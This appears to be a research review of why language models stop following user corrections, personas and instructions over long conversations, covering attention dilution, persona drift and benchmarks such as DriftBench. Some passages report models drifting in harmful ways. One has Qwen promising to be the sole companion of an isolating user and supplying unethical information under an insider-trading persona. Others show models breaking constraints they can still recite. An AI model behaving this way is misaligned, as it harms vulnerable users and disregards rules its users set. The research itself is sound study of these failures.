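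A plausible explanation is that the model has to apply a rule still in force to every new answer while more and more text accumulates after it. When a rule has been withdrawn, the conversation contains both the original request and the message that cancelled it. Later conversation pushes both further back, so it may not change which one the model follows. Adding similar rules makes it harder to tell which request was cancelled, starting with the first answer after the withdrawal.

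More experiments on changing facts add to the evidence that old text competes with new text:

- In *When Context Changes*, Qwen2.5-7B was nearly perfect on long prompts in which a value never changed, but became less accurate as old values accumulated in prompts of the same length. It returned an old value in 331 of its 333 errors.
- *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last* (2026) compared interference in both directions. In all 39 models tested, earlier entries disrupted recall of later ones more than later entries disrupted recall of earlier ones.
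- *Unable to Forget* (2025) found that with enough updates, models' errors moved from recent old values to much earlier ones, and eventually included values that had never appeared in the prompt.

As before, results about facts may not hold for habits or style.

Training provides further evidence that the two failures are separate. When Varshney and Yadav trained Llama to follow single-turn rules, its persistence rose from 80% to 85%, but its relapse rate also rose, from 13% to 16%. If both failures came from a general inability to follow rules, this training should have reduced both.

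Mentioning a withdrawn rule again can lower or raise the rate of relapse. Varshney and Yadav gave the untrained model a correct list of rules at every turn. Relapse was 15% when the list contained only active rules, and 38% when it also named the withdrawn ones under a "do not follow" heading. But in Zhu's test, a single sentence reminding the model that the function was cancelled reduced relapse from 13.5% to 8.7%. The two reminders differed in wording, frequency and task, so it isn't clear which difference mattered.

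The kitchen user's ban on bullet points is an active rule, even though breaking it means returning to an old behaviour. Compliance should therefore follow the declining curve, and checking only the next answer could easily miss a failure at turn 24. If the user had originally asked for bullets and later cancelled that request, checking the next answer would be much more useful.

Compliance with active rules doesn't always decline. *ComplexIF* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on conversations of four to ten user turns. The models followed rules from the opening message as often as rules stated just before the final answer. Adding rules lowered the share of answers that satisfied every rule, from 33% with one rule to 12.5% with three, while the success rate for individual rules stayed between about 33% and 40%.

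Several differences could explain why Xu and colleagues found no decline over roughly the same number of turns as the Llama test. Most of their models were larger or newer, and no rule changed after the user stated it. The earlier replies in each conversation were fixed text written by GPT-5.4 or Claude Opus 4.6, so a tested model couldn't be misled by its own earlier mistakes. If this last difference is the main one, part of the decline in ordinary conversations comes from models copying their own mistakes.

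Stronger models never relapsed in Zhu's test, but that doesn't mean they can track any number of changes. *When Context Changes* includes warehouse and software logs with 2,048 operations. GPT-5.6 Sol correctly reported the current state in 9 of 40 cases and Claude Opus 4.8 in 18, although both got all 40 right when given the final state directly. A kitchen conversation with a few cancelled requests is much closer to Zhu's test than to these logs.

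## Return to the default persona and style

Lapses in tone are harder to spot than the return of bullet points after a user has banned them. Suppose the kitchen user instead gets tired of hearing that every idea is wonderful, and asks the assistant to be blunt and impersonal from now on. The replies could become slightly warmer each time, until at turn 40 the assistant is praising the user's choices again.

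This request concerns the model's persona, the character whose words it produces. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) explains where personas come from. A model first learns to predict text by and about many kinds of people, real and fictional, which requires it to imitate how they think and talk. Developers then train it on conversations between a user and a character called the Assistant to make the Assistant's replies more helpful, accurate and thoughtful. The model can still play the other characters, but the Assistant is the default. Marks and colleagues consider this a useful way to think about models but are unsure how complete it is.

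On this view, a user who corrects a model's tone is asking for a somewhat different character. Training has built the default character into the weights, while the correction is one message in the transcript. Rana found that a model broke a ban on a word more often when it would probably have used the word without the ban. If tone works similarly, a request to drop its usual warmth should be among the harder corrections for a model to keep following.

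### Sarcastic and cold assistants over 100 turns

In *The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction*, Reani, Zhang and Tian (2026) tested this with 100 scripted conversations of 100 turns each, about entertainment, finance, medicine and mental health. DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash each went through every script three times. One run had no special instructions, and in the others a system prompt asked for useful advice in either a mocking, sarcastic manner or a cold, machine-like one.

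A judge model scored all 90,000 replies from 1 to 7 on perceived harm, negative emotion, inappropriate communication, empathic language and human-likeness. Reani and colleagues then compared each reply with the same model's default reply at the same point in the same script:

distance from default = |score with the persona − score without it|

The sarcasm score is the average of the first three measures, and the coldness score is the average of the last two. The matched baseline matters because a conversation's subject can change the tone of any reply. A shrinking distance means the model's answers are becoming more like those it would have given without the persona.

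| Model and style | Early distance | Late distance | Share lost | Fitted change, turns 1 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, sarcastic | 2.78 | 1.16 | 58% | −2.47 |
| GPT-4o-mini, sarcastic | 2.84 | 1.12 | 61% | −2.56 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, sarcastic | 3.80 | 3.65 | 4% | −0.23 |
| DeepSeek-V3, cold | 2.71 | 1.96 | 28% | −1.15 |
| GPT-4o-mini, cold | 2.61 | 2.12 | 19% | −0.73 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, cold | 2.97 | 2.51 | 15% | −0.69 |

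The cold style weakened in all three models, but most of it remained. Sarcasm mostly disappeared in two models and hardly changed in Gemini. The sarcastic prompt included an instruction to annoy the user on purpose, so training may discourage sarcasm more strongly than coldness. In a separate test, only Gemini adopted an openly harmful persona, and it did so in all 100 trials. Perhaps its training discourages unpleasant characters less in general, though three models are too few to establish a pattern.

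The distance can also shrink because the default itself changes. DeepSeek's scores for empathy and human-likeness under the cold prompt each rose by 0.82 points over the 100 turns, but its distance from the default fell by 1.15 points. This implies that DeepSeek without the prompt became less warm by the other 0.33 points. By the same subtraction, the default becoming less warm accounts for roughly 29% of the convergence in DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini and 42% in Gemini. For sarcasm, the default barely changed.

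The judge's empathy scores correlated closely with human ratings (0.97), but its human-likeness scores correlated only moderately (0.54). The judge was also given example ratings chosen partly by persona and stage of the conversation, which could have introduced a trend. But all three models went through the same procedure, and Gemini's sarcasm stayed nearly constant, which suggests that the choice of examples doesn't explain the large declines in the other two.

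Reani and colleagues treat their system prompts as an upper limit on what users could achieve with ordinary messages. That is plausible, but they did not test user corrections.

Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Personas?*, also found that models return to their default persona. They gave seven models the personas of eight fictional characters, including HAL 9000 and a vampire, in dialogues of more than 100 rounds. Some dialogues were interviews with the character, and others were ordinary requests, such as for recipes and travel plans. The personas faded faster in the ordinary requests, which are closer to a conversation about a kitchen.

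To see what replaced the characters, the researchers looked for word patterns that distinguished replies with a persona from replies without one. They found 41% fewer such patterns after the full dialogue than at the start. Patterns typical of the characters became rarer while those typical of the default became more common, so the models weren't simply becoming erratic. Every dialogue fit inside the model's context window, so lost text wasn't the cause. Larger models lost less of the persona, but even the largest lost some. Li and colleagues had earlier reported drift from assigned personas within eight rounds.

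### The Assistant Axis

Scores for tone describe only the output. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for the default persona in the activations of three models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. Activations are the numbers that a model computes at each layer as it processes text. Together, a layer's activations can be treated as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. The researchers found the direction that separates the Assistant from other characters as follows:

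1. They listed 275 roles, such as consultant, jester and ghost, and wrote five system prompts for each.
2. Each model answered 240 questions under every prompt, giving 1,200 answers per role.
3. A judge model identified the answers that actually expressed the role. The average activations over those answers gave a point for that role.
4. The models answered the same questions as themselves, which gave a point for the default Assistant.
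5. The researchers subtracted the average of the role points from the Assistant's point.

The result is the Assistant Axis:

axis = average activations as the Assistant − average activations across the roles

Projecting a reply's activations onto this direction gives a single number for how Assistant-like the model's internal state is. To test whether the direction affects behaviour, the researchers altered the activations directly. Pushing them away from the Assistant end made models more likely to claim a human life story or invent a new name for themselves.

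Lu and colleagues then simulated conversations about coding, writing, emotional problems and the nature of AI. For each subject, they invented five users with 20 topics each and ran 100 conversations of up to 15 turns. Kimi K2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 or GPT-5 played the user, and the tested model had no system prompt.

The models stayed within the Assistant's usual range in coding and writing conversations but moved far from it in therapy-like and philosophical ones, whichever model played the user. Nobody had assigned them a persona, so they were drifting from their default one. Models can therefore drift from an assigned character towards the Assistant, or from the Assistant towards something else. In one of the paper's case studies, Qwen ended up promising to be the sole companion of a user who was withdrawing from other people.

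The paper also has an example of activations moving back toward the Assistant end. A user told Qwen to play an information broker who helps with insider trading, and the model's activations moved away from that end. Ordinary requests for explanations and practical advice gradually brought them back. Qwen had consistently given unethical information before this, but it then refused a request about obtaining a fake passport in half of the repeated runs.

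A statistical analysis suggests why the type of request matters so much. The content of the user's latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far it had moved from the previous reply. A model's position thus depended more on what the user had just said than on where the model had been before. (The user's messages also depend on the earlier conversation, so the two influences aren't fully separate.)

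This could explain why the fictional characters faded faster during ordinary tasks, since practical questions keep models near the Assistant end. It may also help explain why the cold style in Reani and colleagues' study faded more in mental health conversations (1.29 points) and medical ones (0.92) than in finance and entertainment (about 0.6), since emotional messages prompt warm replies. Still, the axis measures resemblance to the Assistant, and a blunt, impersonal assistant might score nearly as high on it as a friendly one.

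The finding that coding conversations don't drift also needs a qualification. In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) forked real coding sessions and asked the models personal questions, such as their favourite programming language. A model might say it has no preferences after a control conversation of meaningless text, but might choose Python after a real session. After reading one long session, at least 17 of 23 models shifted by 0.30 or more on a scale from 0 to 3.

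The shift appeared early and did not keep growing. Its size is uncertain because five judge models disagreed about its average direction when the researchers extended the test to 57 sessions. In a September 2026 extension, Claude Opus 5 shifted by 1.20 points and GPT-6 barely shifted. Lu and colleagues measured activations while models answered coding questions, so a model could stay near the Assistant end during the coding work and still answer personal questions differently afterwards.

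### When the persona is only in the history

A persona can appear in the system prompt, in the earlier conversation, or in both. *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (Fraile Navarro, 2026) separates the two. The study began after a personal agent named Paul, running on Claude Opus 4.5, started referring to Paul as someone else. The agent received regular automated messages telling it to check whether anything needed attention. Fraile Navarro first suspected that these checks had displaced the persona, but could not reproduce the failure in 46 attempts with the persona in the system prompt.

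The cause was a software fault. The program included Paul's description in the system prompt when a session began, but left it out whenever the session resumed. The conversation history remained, including Paul's earlier replies. Fraile Navarro calls this failure latent identity reversion, because the model can return to its underlying identity while information about the persona is still in its input.

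In the main experiment, each session went through 1, 3, 7 or 15 automated checks before a person wrote to the agent. The agent failed in none of the 20 sessions that had the persona in every system prompt, and in 37 of the 40 that had it only at the start. Failures included treating Paul as a third party and not recognising that the user was writing through Discord, a chat service. The agent failed after a single check in all ten sessions tested, so the persona did not fade gradually.

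The history could sometimes sustain the persona by itself. When the session contained a conversation rich in details about Paul instead of an automated check, the agent kept the persona in all 20 sessions after the description disappeared. Restoring the description also worked every time Fraile Navarro tried it, including in five sessions where the agent had already begun treating Paul as someone else. (*Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) compares the timing of such interventions.)

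User correction was much less effective. In the original incident, normal conversation resumed after the user contradicted the agent, but the same message restored it in only 13 of the 37 failed sessions. Fraile Navarro then took agents that seemed to have recovered and asked them who was speaking. Only 1 of 18 answered as Paul, compared with 17 of 17 agents whose system prompt still contained the persona. Fraile Navarro revised the categories used for these counts after coders disagreed, but the original categories gave similar results (0 of 18 and 15 of 17).

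A correction typed into a chat is in the weaker position because it exists only in the history. The kitchen user's request for bluntness might be even weaker than Paul's persona, which was supported by a whole conversation in the successful sessions. But the comparison has limits. When Paul's description disappeared, a long system prompt for the coding tool Claude Code remained, and the agents generally reverted to calling themselves Claude. A user's correction doesn't always conflict so directly with the system prompt. The study also covered only one model, and an agent can misstate its name while still using the right tone.

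### How deep a correction goes

After a user objects, a model may apologise and criticise its own answers. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, examined whether such a self-critique also changes the model's internal state. They trained a simple classifier to distinguish true from false answers to general questions using the model's activations. They then calculated how well the true answers stood apart from the false ones:

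margin = sum over all questions of (score for the true answer − score for the false answer)

A positive margin means that the classifier scores the activations for true answers as more "factual". The researchers gave Gemma 3 27B a prewritten conversation in which the model endorses the spiritual power of chakras and eventually calls itself a god. The margin became negative for questions about those claims but stayed about the same for basic science questions. Gemma's accuracy on the chakra questions fell from 78% to zero.

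The researchers then added a closing exchange in which the user asks for a review of the conversation and the assistant criticises its earlier answers for reinforcing misleading ideas. The margin moved substantially back towards the correct answers but did not become positive. The margin for general questions also fell slightly, although Gemma still answered about 95% of them correctly.

So the self-critique changed how the model processed the questions that followed, not just the wording of one reply. But it did not cancel the influence of the earlier conversation, even though it was a far more explicit admission of the problem than a simple "understood".

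The change may also be easy to undo. In another script, two models argued about whether they were conscious, and the margin swung back and forth as Gemma processed each side's messages. Lampinen and colleagues interpret this as the model playing whichever role the conversation suggests, without a deeper change in what it knows. If a correction works by suggesting a new role, later messages could suggest the old one again. The evidence about tone is only suggestive, because the self-critique test used one conversation about factual claims and the researchers did not show that these activations caused the model's answers.

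### Conversations that settle elsewhere

A fading persona doesn't necessarily return to the default. Ko and Geiping (2026) argue in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* that conversations settle into stable patterns that depend on which models take part. They had pairs of models debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns. They represented the content and style of each reply as a list of 384 numbers, then subtracted the average for its topic to make debates on different topics comparable.

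When a model debated a copy of itself, the conversations started in a region shared by all the models and then moved to a region characteristic of that model. Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, often commented on the conversation itself. The models separated in the same way when the researchers replaced the opposing roles with neutral ones, so the debate format didn't cause this.

In debates between different models, the researchers measured how much closer the two finished than they had when each debated itself:

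contraction = 1 − (distance between their endpoints together / distance between their endpoints alone)

The average was 23.6%, but partners did not influence each other equally. On a scale where 0 means no movement towards the partner's usual endpoint and 1 means reaching it, Claude Haiku averaged 0.27 and GPT-4.1 nano 0.67. Models also moved in directions that this scale doesn't capture, so their final styles weren't just a blend of the two partners' usual styles.

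These debates moved away from their shared starting region, whereas a simple decay towards the default should make long conversations resemble fresh ones. The 100-turn study is consistent with this movement away from the start, since even models without an assigned persona cooled over time. The sarcasm results fit a return to the default better, because the default barely changed while the sarcastic replies moved towards it. The stable level of divergence that Dongre and colleagues reported fits either account, because it doesn't show what kind of behaviour a conversation has settled into.

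Two models talking to each other can keep reinforcing each other's habits, whereas the kitchen user asks new questions about plumbing or tiles. The Assistant Axis results suggest that such questions strongly influence the next reply, so the patterns Ko and Geiping found may be weaker in ordinary chats. But Ko and Geiping's results suggest that a request for bluntness might also fade because the assistant starts to match a user who keeps writing enthusiastic messages.

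## Does the model stop attending to the correction?

The usual explanation for lapses is that a model attends less to an instruction as more text builds up after it. Gamage uses this to explain why models broke the bans on bullet points, but inferred it from their answers without measuring attention. Other researchers have measured attention inside the model, and a few have changed it to see what happens.

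### Attention as a share of a fixed total

Each layer of a language model contains many attention heads, small units that draw information from earlier tokens. A head gives every token it can see a score, then converts the scores into weights that add up to 1:

weight of a token = e^(its score) / sum of e^(score) over all visible tokens

In an invented example, suppose a model's context contains only the tokens "no", "bullets", "tile" and "sink", and one head scores them 2, 1, 0 and 0. The weights are 61%, 22%, 8% and 8%. The attention share of a passage is the sum of the weights on its tokens, so "no bullets" has a share of 83%. Adding 100 tokens that each score 0 lowers that share to 9%, even though the scores for "no" and "bullets" have not changed.

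Under uniform attention, every token has the same score, so a 200-token instruction gets 10% of the attention at 2,000 tokens and 1% at 20,000. The 25-token kitchen correction would get about 0.3% when the user asks about the contractor's quote.

Trained heads weight tokens very unevenly. If the head in the example had scored "no" and "bullets" at 7 and 6, they would together still have 94% of the weight after the extra 100 tokens. Adding text always takes some weight from earlier text, but how much depends on the scores a model has learned to give.

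### Two chatbots and a fading system prompt

The idea that shrinking attention causes drift comes from the experiment in which Li and colleagues had two chatbots talk for eight rounds. They wrote 100 system prompts that set things like the chatbot's language, character or answer format. Each prompt came with a probe question and a short program that scored the reply from 0 to 1. For "Always reply in French", the score was a language detector's confidence that the reply was in French.

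LLaMA-2-70B's average score across 200 conversations fell steadily over the eight rounds. GPT-3.5 did better but still lost about 10%. LLaMA also gradually began to follow the other chatbot's instruction, which it could infer only from the way that chatbot wrote. The researchers tested whether this influence caused the drift by leaving the other chatbot's system prompt blank, and concluded that it did not.

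They then tracked the share of LLaMA-2-7B's attention that went to the system prompt in 12 conversations. The share stayed almost constant while the model wrote a reply, then dropped sharply before the next one. If the model had attended to all tokens equally, the share would have declined smoothly, without sharp drops between turns.

Their explanation is geometric. A model represents each token as a direction in a space with thousands of dimensions, and the tokens of a system prompt point in roughly similar directions, forming a narrow cone. Under simplifying assumptions, they prove that text the model writes stays close to this cone, while a user's text can point elsewhere and widen it. On this account, the user's messages weaken the system prompt's influence much more than the model's own replies do.

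Li and colleagues say these measurements show only that drift and falling attention occur together. Even this claim goes further than their evidence, because they measured drift in the 70-billion-parameter model but plotted attention for a single head of the 7-billion-parameter one.

To test the idea, they designed split-softmax, which raises the system prompt's attention share while the model is running. If π is the original share, the new one is:

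new share = π^k, with k between 0 and 1

With k = 0.5, a 4% share of attention becomes 20%. The method multiplies every weight inside the system prompt by π^k/π (here 5) and every weight outside it by (1 − π^k)/(1 − π) (here 0.83), so the weights still sum to 1. A smaller k gives a stronger boost, and k = 1 changes nothing.

Split-softmax made LLaMA-2-70B follow its system prompt more closely, but it also lowered the model's score on MMLU, a broad exam of general knowledge. The researchers compared it with two alternatives: repeating the system prompt before the user's messages, and amplifying the system prompt's effect on each next word. For the same drop in MMLU score, the model followed its system prompt at least as closely with split-softmax as with either alternative. This comparison used only five of the system prompts.

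Split-softmax worked best early in the conversation, and repetition worked better later. This fits poorly with the theory that falling attention is the main problem. The formula multiplies a 4% share of attention by 5 but a 1% share by 10, so under that theory split-softmax should have helped most in the later rounds.

Even a clear success would have left the cause uncertain. Speaking louder helps a listener in a noisy room even if the speaker hadn't been getting quieter.

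### Measuring what remains of a prompt

Xiang (2026) measured the loss of influence more directly in *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers*. Xiang gave a model two different prompts, followed both with the same passage of Wikipedia text, and compared the model's internal states at each point in the passage. Since the passage is identical, any remaining difference must come from the prompts.

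The difference shrank roughly as a power of the number of tokens since the prompt:

remaining difference ∝ t^(−α)

Under uniform attention, a fixed prompt's share of attention falls as 1/t, which corresponds to an α of 1. Beyond the first layers, trained models had an α of about 0.55 to 0.7. At an α of 0.65, ten times as much text reduces the difference by a factor of 4.5, compared with 10 under uniform attention. The size of the original difference didn't affect the rate. In one small model, the difference between two unrelated sentences faded as quickly as the difference between two sentences that varied by a single word.

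The influence fades more slowly than 1/t partly because later tokens absorb some information from the prompt, and tokens after them can then draw on it indirectly. Xiang calls this relay.

Xiang also proves that, under certain conditions, the difference must eventually shrink at least as fast as 1/t, apart from logarithmic factors. But judging by the figures for a small trained model, this guarantee becomes informative for a prompt as short as the kitchen correction only at hundreds of millions of tokens. The theorem is therefore no practical help in predicting when a user's correction will lapse, and the measured rates matter more.

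The causal experiment increased the scores that later tokens give to the prompt by an amount that grows with length:

new score = old score + s × ln((q + 1) / P)

Here q is the position of the later token, P is the length of the prompt and s is the strength of the boost. With s = 1, this exactly cancels the dilution that uniform attention would cause. As a placebo, Xiang gave the same boost to an equally long stretch of text just after the prompt. The table shows α in the deepest layer measured, along with the rise in perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text:

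| Strength of boost | α, prompt boosted | Rise in perplexity | α, placebo | Rise in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.65 | none | 0.65 | none |
| 0.5 | 0.48 | 2.6% | 0.63 | 1.3% |
| 1 | 0.25 | 16.1% | 0.53 | 10.3% |

Boosting the prompt slowed the fading much more than the placebo did. The placebo probably had some effect because the text just after the prompt relays the prompt's influence. In an early training checkpoint of the same model, tuning the boost for each head removed most of the fading. In the finished model, this tuning overcorrected, so the prompt's influence grew slightly with distance, and perplexity rose by at least 140%.

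This is much better evidence than two declines that happen together. It shows that diluted attention accounts for most of the fading in these models' internal states. But the table comes from a model with 160 million parameters and no chat training, processing text unrelated to its prompt. A model may also still follow an instruction after its internal trace has faded.

For the behavioural tests, Xiang told two small chat models to answer only in French. When the smaller model wrote single replies of 2,048 tokens, 31% were entirely in French without a boost and 94% with a boost of 0.5. The larger model, with 1.5 billion parameters, also had eight-turn conversations with a user who wrote in English. It stayed in French throughout 25 of 32 conversations without a boost and 29 with one.

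A constant boost of the same average strength gave 28. If the instruction had failed because its attention share kept shrinking, a boost that grew with the conversation should have clearly beaten a constant one. With 32 conversations per condition, the comparison could have missed a real advantage, and Xiang treats even the gain from 25 to 29 as only a trend. Still, the results suggest the model gave the instruction too little weight all along.

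More attention also made the larger model more likely to talk about the instruction itself. The share of its long single replies in which it did so rose from 19% to between 56% and 69%. A kitchen assistant with this problem might write in prose but keep mentioning that it isn't using bullet points.

### Turns or tokens

Xiang agrees with Li and colleagues that diluted attention weakens instructions. Li and colleagues found sudden drops between turns and level stretches within each reply, whereas Xiang describes a gradual decline that depends on how much text has accumulated, regardless of who wrote it.

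Suppose a conversation is 1,000 tokens long, including a 200-token instruction, and the model writes a 500-token reply. Under uniform attention, the instruction's share of attention falls from 20% to 13% during that reply. According to Li and colleagues, the share should hardly change until the user's next message. A user who wants a correction to last would do better to keep the assistant's answers short if Xiang is right, and to send fewer messages if Li and colleagues are right.

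The two papers measured different things, so both could be accurate. Li and colleagues plotted attention weights during a dialogue, while Xiang mainly measured internal states over continuous text, which has no turn boundaries where a drop could appear. Xiang did measure attention in the first layer of one model, where it followed the 1/t law on average but varied by about 30% above and below it.

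One of Xiang's preliminary results counts against the geometric explanation. Text written by the model made the prompt fade at about the same rate as text written by people, although the theory predicts that the model's own text should cause little fading.

Xiang also warns that attention weights are a poor guide to how information moves through a model. They miss information relayed through other tokens, and trained models place a lot of weight on attention sinks, which are tokens, such as the first one, that attract attention without carrying much information. A system prompt sits where sinks usually form, so some of the share of attention that Li and colleagues tracked may have had nothing to do with the instruction.

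### Attention in lapses and successes

In *RefuteBench 2.0*, Yan and colleagues looked at attention to actual corrections. They randomly chose one conversation for each combination of task and correction type, six in all, and plotted how strongly Qwen2.5-7B attended to each earlier part of the conversation, using the highest value from any head in any layer. The model attended mostly to the system prompt and recent text.

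When the user kept criticising the same piece of work, the model's attention to the first criticism was close to zero by the last answer. The model still attended occasionally to a correction that was followed by unrelated requests. Yan and colleagues conclude that this low attention explains the forgetting.

The paper's own scores suggest the opposite. After two further criticisms, Qwen2.5-7B still scored between 4.24 and 4.45 out of 5 for satisfying the first one, although it barely attended to it by then. After three unrelated requests, it attended to the first criticism somewhat more, but its scores ranged from 3.20 to 4.26. This is probably because each revision already incorporated the earlier criticisms, so the model could follow them by building on its last draft. Six conversations are too few to establish either this explanation or the original one.

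Comparing failures with successes is more informative, because both kinds of conversation get longer. *Why Can't They Remember?* (2026) did this for models that take speech as input and must recall something from an earlier turn. It counted how many turns it took to account for 90% of the model's attention. The counts for failures and successes differed by at most 0.1 turns, so attention was spread about as widely in both.

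*Do VLAs Really Follow Instructions?* (2026) examined robot-control models that had failed to follow spoken-style corrections to a task. The correction received between 0.41 and 1.03 times as much attention as the original instruction, depending on the model. Even the models that gave both about equal attention did not clearly respond better to the right correction than to its opposite. The researchers suspect the models fail because instructions rarely change partway through a task in their training data.

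Rana found something similar for forbidden words. How the model divided its attention between the word and the "don't" didn't predict whether it would obey the ban. In the last few layers, attention heads lowered the forbidden word's probability, while the feed-forward parts of the network, which process each token separately, raised it. When the model broke the ban, the heads lowered the probability less and the feed-forward parts raised it more. The heads' output therefore mattered, even though where they attended didn't predict the outcome.

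More attention to a rule can even accompany failure. *On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving* (2026) gave seven models maths problems with added rules. Near the end of their answers, the models attended more to the rules in failed attempts than in successful ones. Failure here may mean a wrong answer rather than a broken rule. If so, the result resembles that of split-softmax, where more attention to the instruction made performance on the task worse.

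### Length and position in current models

Attention to earlier text is necessary. *Lost in the Prompt Order* (2026) asked 21 models multiple-choice questions about a passage, then blocked the answer options from attending to the passage. Average accuracy fell by 26.8 points, to about 42%.

Order also matters because a token can attend only to what came before it. If the options precede the passage, the model processes them without knowing what the passage contains, and the study found that repeating them afterwards improved accuracy. Similarly, the kitchen assistant processes "no bullet points" at turn 4, before the contractor question appears, and its internal representation of those words never changes. It can connect the instruction to the question only when it processes the later text.

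Older models had obvious trouble with long inputs. The best-known finding, called "lost in the middle", was that models of 2023 used information at the start or end of a long input better than information in between. In 2025, Chroma's *Context Rot* tested 18 models of the GPT-4.1 and Claude 4 generation and found that they became less reliable as the input grew, even on tasks as simple as copying repeated words. (Chroma sells a database for retrieving only the relevant text, so it has an interest in this result, though it fits the other evidence from that period.)

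Retrieval has improved quickly since then. In one demanding test, a model must find a particular passage among eight similar ones hidden in a long conversation. *Long Context Benchmarks* (2026) reports that in March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 76% with a million tokens of input, and GPT-5.4 scored 36.6% with between half a million and a million. The programmer Simon Willison reports that GPT-6 Astra, released that September, scored 96.3% over the same range of input lengths as GPT-5.4 and 100% with half as much text.

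The kitchen conversation before the contractor question is about 9,000 tokens. The strongest current models can pick out one of eight near-duplicates from more than half a million tokens, so they can easily find a correction twenty turns back. Inability to reach the text is therefore no longer a plausible explanation when these models stop following a correction.

But in these retrieval tests, the prompt specifies what to look for. The contractor question doesn't mention formatting, so nothing in it directs the model to the correction. A model that scores well on retrieval may therefore still fail to apply a correction when the user hasn't asked about it.

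### What falling attention leaves unexplained

Instructions in the same place lapse at very different rates, and distance can't explain the difference because it affects them all equally. All eight of Gamage's rules came from one short file, yet by turn 25 Mistral Large 3 mostly broke the ban on bullet points and still obeyed the ban on "however". In the 100-turn persona study, DeepSeek-V3 lost much more of its sarcasm than of its coldness, although both instructions came from the system prompt. Extra text alone also explained at most 38% of the added failures in Gamage's test with neutral tool descriptions.

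The experiments on changed facts are even harder to explain by distance alone. In *Lost with a Map*, half of the models depended more on the old value than on the new one after four turns, even though the old value was further back. If influence only faded with distance, the newer value should have kept its advantage.

Competition between instructions and other text explains these results better. *Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models* (2025) develops this idea into a theory in which the instruction is one set of rules and everything else in the input competes with it. The model breaks the instruction when the competing text outweighs it, and adding a fixed amount to the instruction's attention scores helps the model follow it. More text can still cause a lapse in this theory because it may add competition.

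The model's habits matter too. An instruction that has lost some of its influence may still be strong enough to keep out "however", which the model would seldom have used anyway, but too weak to keep bullet points out of an incident summary, where it usually would use them. Falling attention would then contribute to lapses without determining which corrections fail. I think this is the most plausible reading of the evidence, but the interventions behind it used small or old models, and most tested opening instructions rather than corrections.

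A direct test would hold a correction's attention share constant through a fifty-turn conversation and check whether lapses still became more common. Xiang's eight-turn conversations in French are the closest attempt so far. Gamage proposes a useful companion test, in which experimenters edit the model's earlier replies to follow every rule and then have it answer late in the conversation. If the model still lapsed, its own past mistakes could not be the cause.

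## Rules remembered but not obeyed

Suppose the kitchen user, annoyed by the bulleted list, asks the assistant to repeat the formatting rule, and it correctly answers that it should write in prose. The model can still find the correction in the transcript, so "forgetting" describes this lapse poorly.

### Research proposals under pressure

Kruthof built the DriftBench benchmark to distinguish forgetting a rule from remembering it but breaking it. It contains 38 research briefs from 24 fields. Each brief gives an objective, five to eight hard constraints (such as a budget cap or a minimum sample size), and three to five banned moves. The model writes a research proposal either in a single message or over six turns. In the six-turn conversations, the user either says only "Continue." (the neutral condition) or keeps asking for improvements, such as "Add one more component" (the pressure condition).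 A checkpoint condition applies the same pressure but adds two turns in which the model has to go back over the brief.

Seven models worked through every brief twice in each condition, which produced 2,116 usable runs. In the forked copies described earlier, the models restated the objective, constraints and banned moves with 97.3% accuracy on average. Most of the errors came from answers that ran out of space. With more space, Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy rose from 81.2% to 100%.

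A judge model then scored how well each final proposal followed the hard constraints. A score of 4 means that it respected all of them, 3 means that it stretched one or handled it ambiguously, and 2 or lower means at least one clear violation. Kruthof's main measure is the knows-but-violates rate:

knows-but-violates rate = pressure runs with recall of at least 80% and a score below 4 / all pressure runs

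Two judges, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, scored the same proposals. The table shows the rate under each, along with the share of pressure runs that had a clear violation, in percent:

| Model | Knows but violates (Opus) | Knows but violates (GPT-5.4) | Clear violation (Opus) | Clear violation (GPT-5.4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 7.9 | 42.1 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 15.8 | 68.4 | 0 | 0 |
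| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 25.0 | 80.3 | 0 | 7.9 |
| Qwen3-235B | 55.4 | 95.9 | 1.4 | 41.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 75.0 | 98.7 | 2.6 | 57.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 76.3 | 96.1 | 0 | 31.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 93.4 | 96.1 | 26.3 | 47.4 |

Under the Opus judge, 91% of the runs that count towards the rate only stretched a constraint, so "violates" is a strong word for most of them.

The rate also includes rules that the model never followed. The average scores imply that about 22% of single-message proposals already fell short of a 4 under Opus, and about 72% under GPT-5.4. Pressure therefore added roughly 28 percentage points under Opus but about 10 under GPT-5.4. Flash-Lite, for example, fell short in 42% of runs after the first turn, before any pressure, and in 79% after the second.

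The two judges agreed much more closely on how far scores fell under pressure than on the scores themselves. GPT-5.4 scored proposals about half a point lower than Opus did, but from the single-message condition to the pressure condition, the average score fell by 0.32 points under Opus and 0.34 under GPT-5.4. Both judges ranked GPT-5.4 as the most compliant model, although GPT-5.4 was judging itself in one of those rankings. Both also found that every model's proposals became more complicated under pressure, but they disagreed about which model was worst.

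Four volunteers, including Kruthof, also rated a sample of proposals without knowing which model or condition had produced them. They found a clear violation in 2 of 26 single-message proposals, 3 of 14 neutral ones and 15 of 41 (37%) written under pressure. The two judges' overall rates of clear violations under pressure were lower, at 4% and 27%. The raters varied a lot in strictness. One flagged 86 violations in a set of 55 proposals, while another flagged 15. Unlike the judges, the raters didn't see the checklist at the end of each proposal where the model assessed its own compliance.

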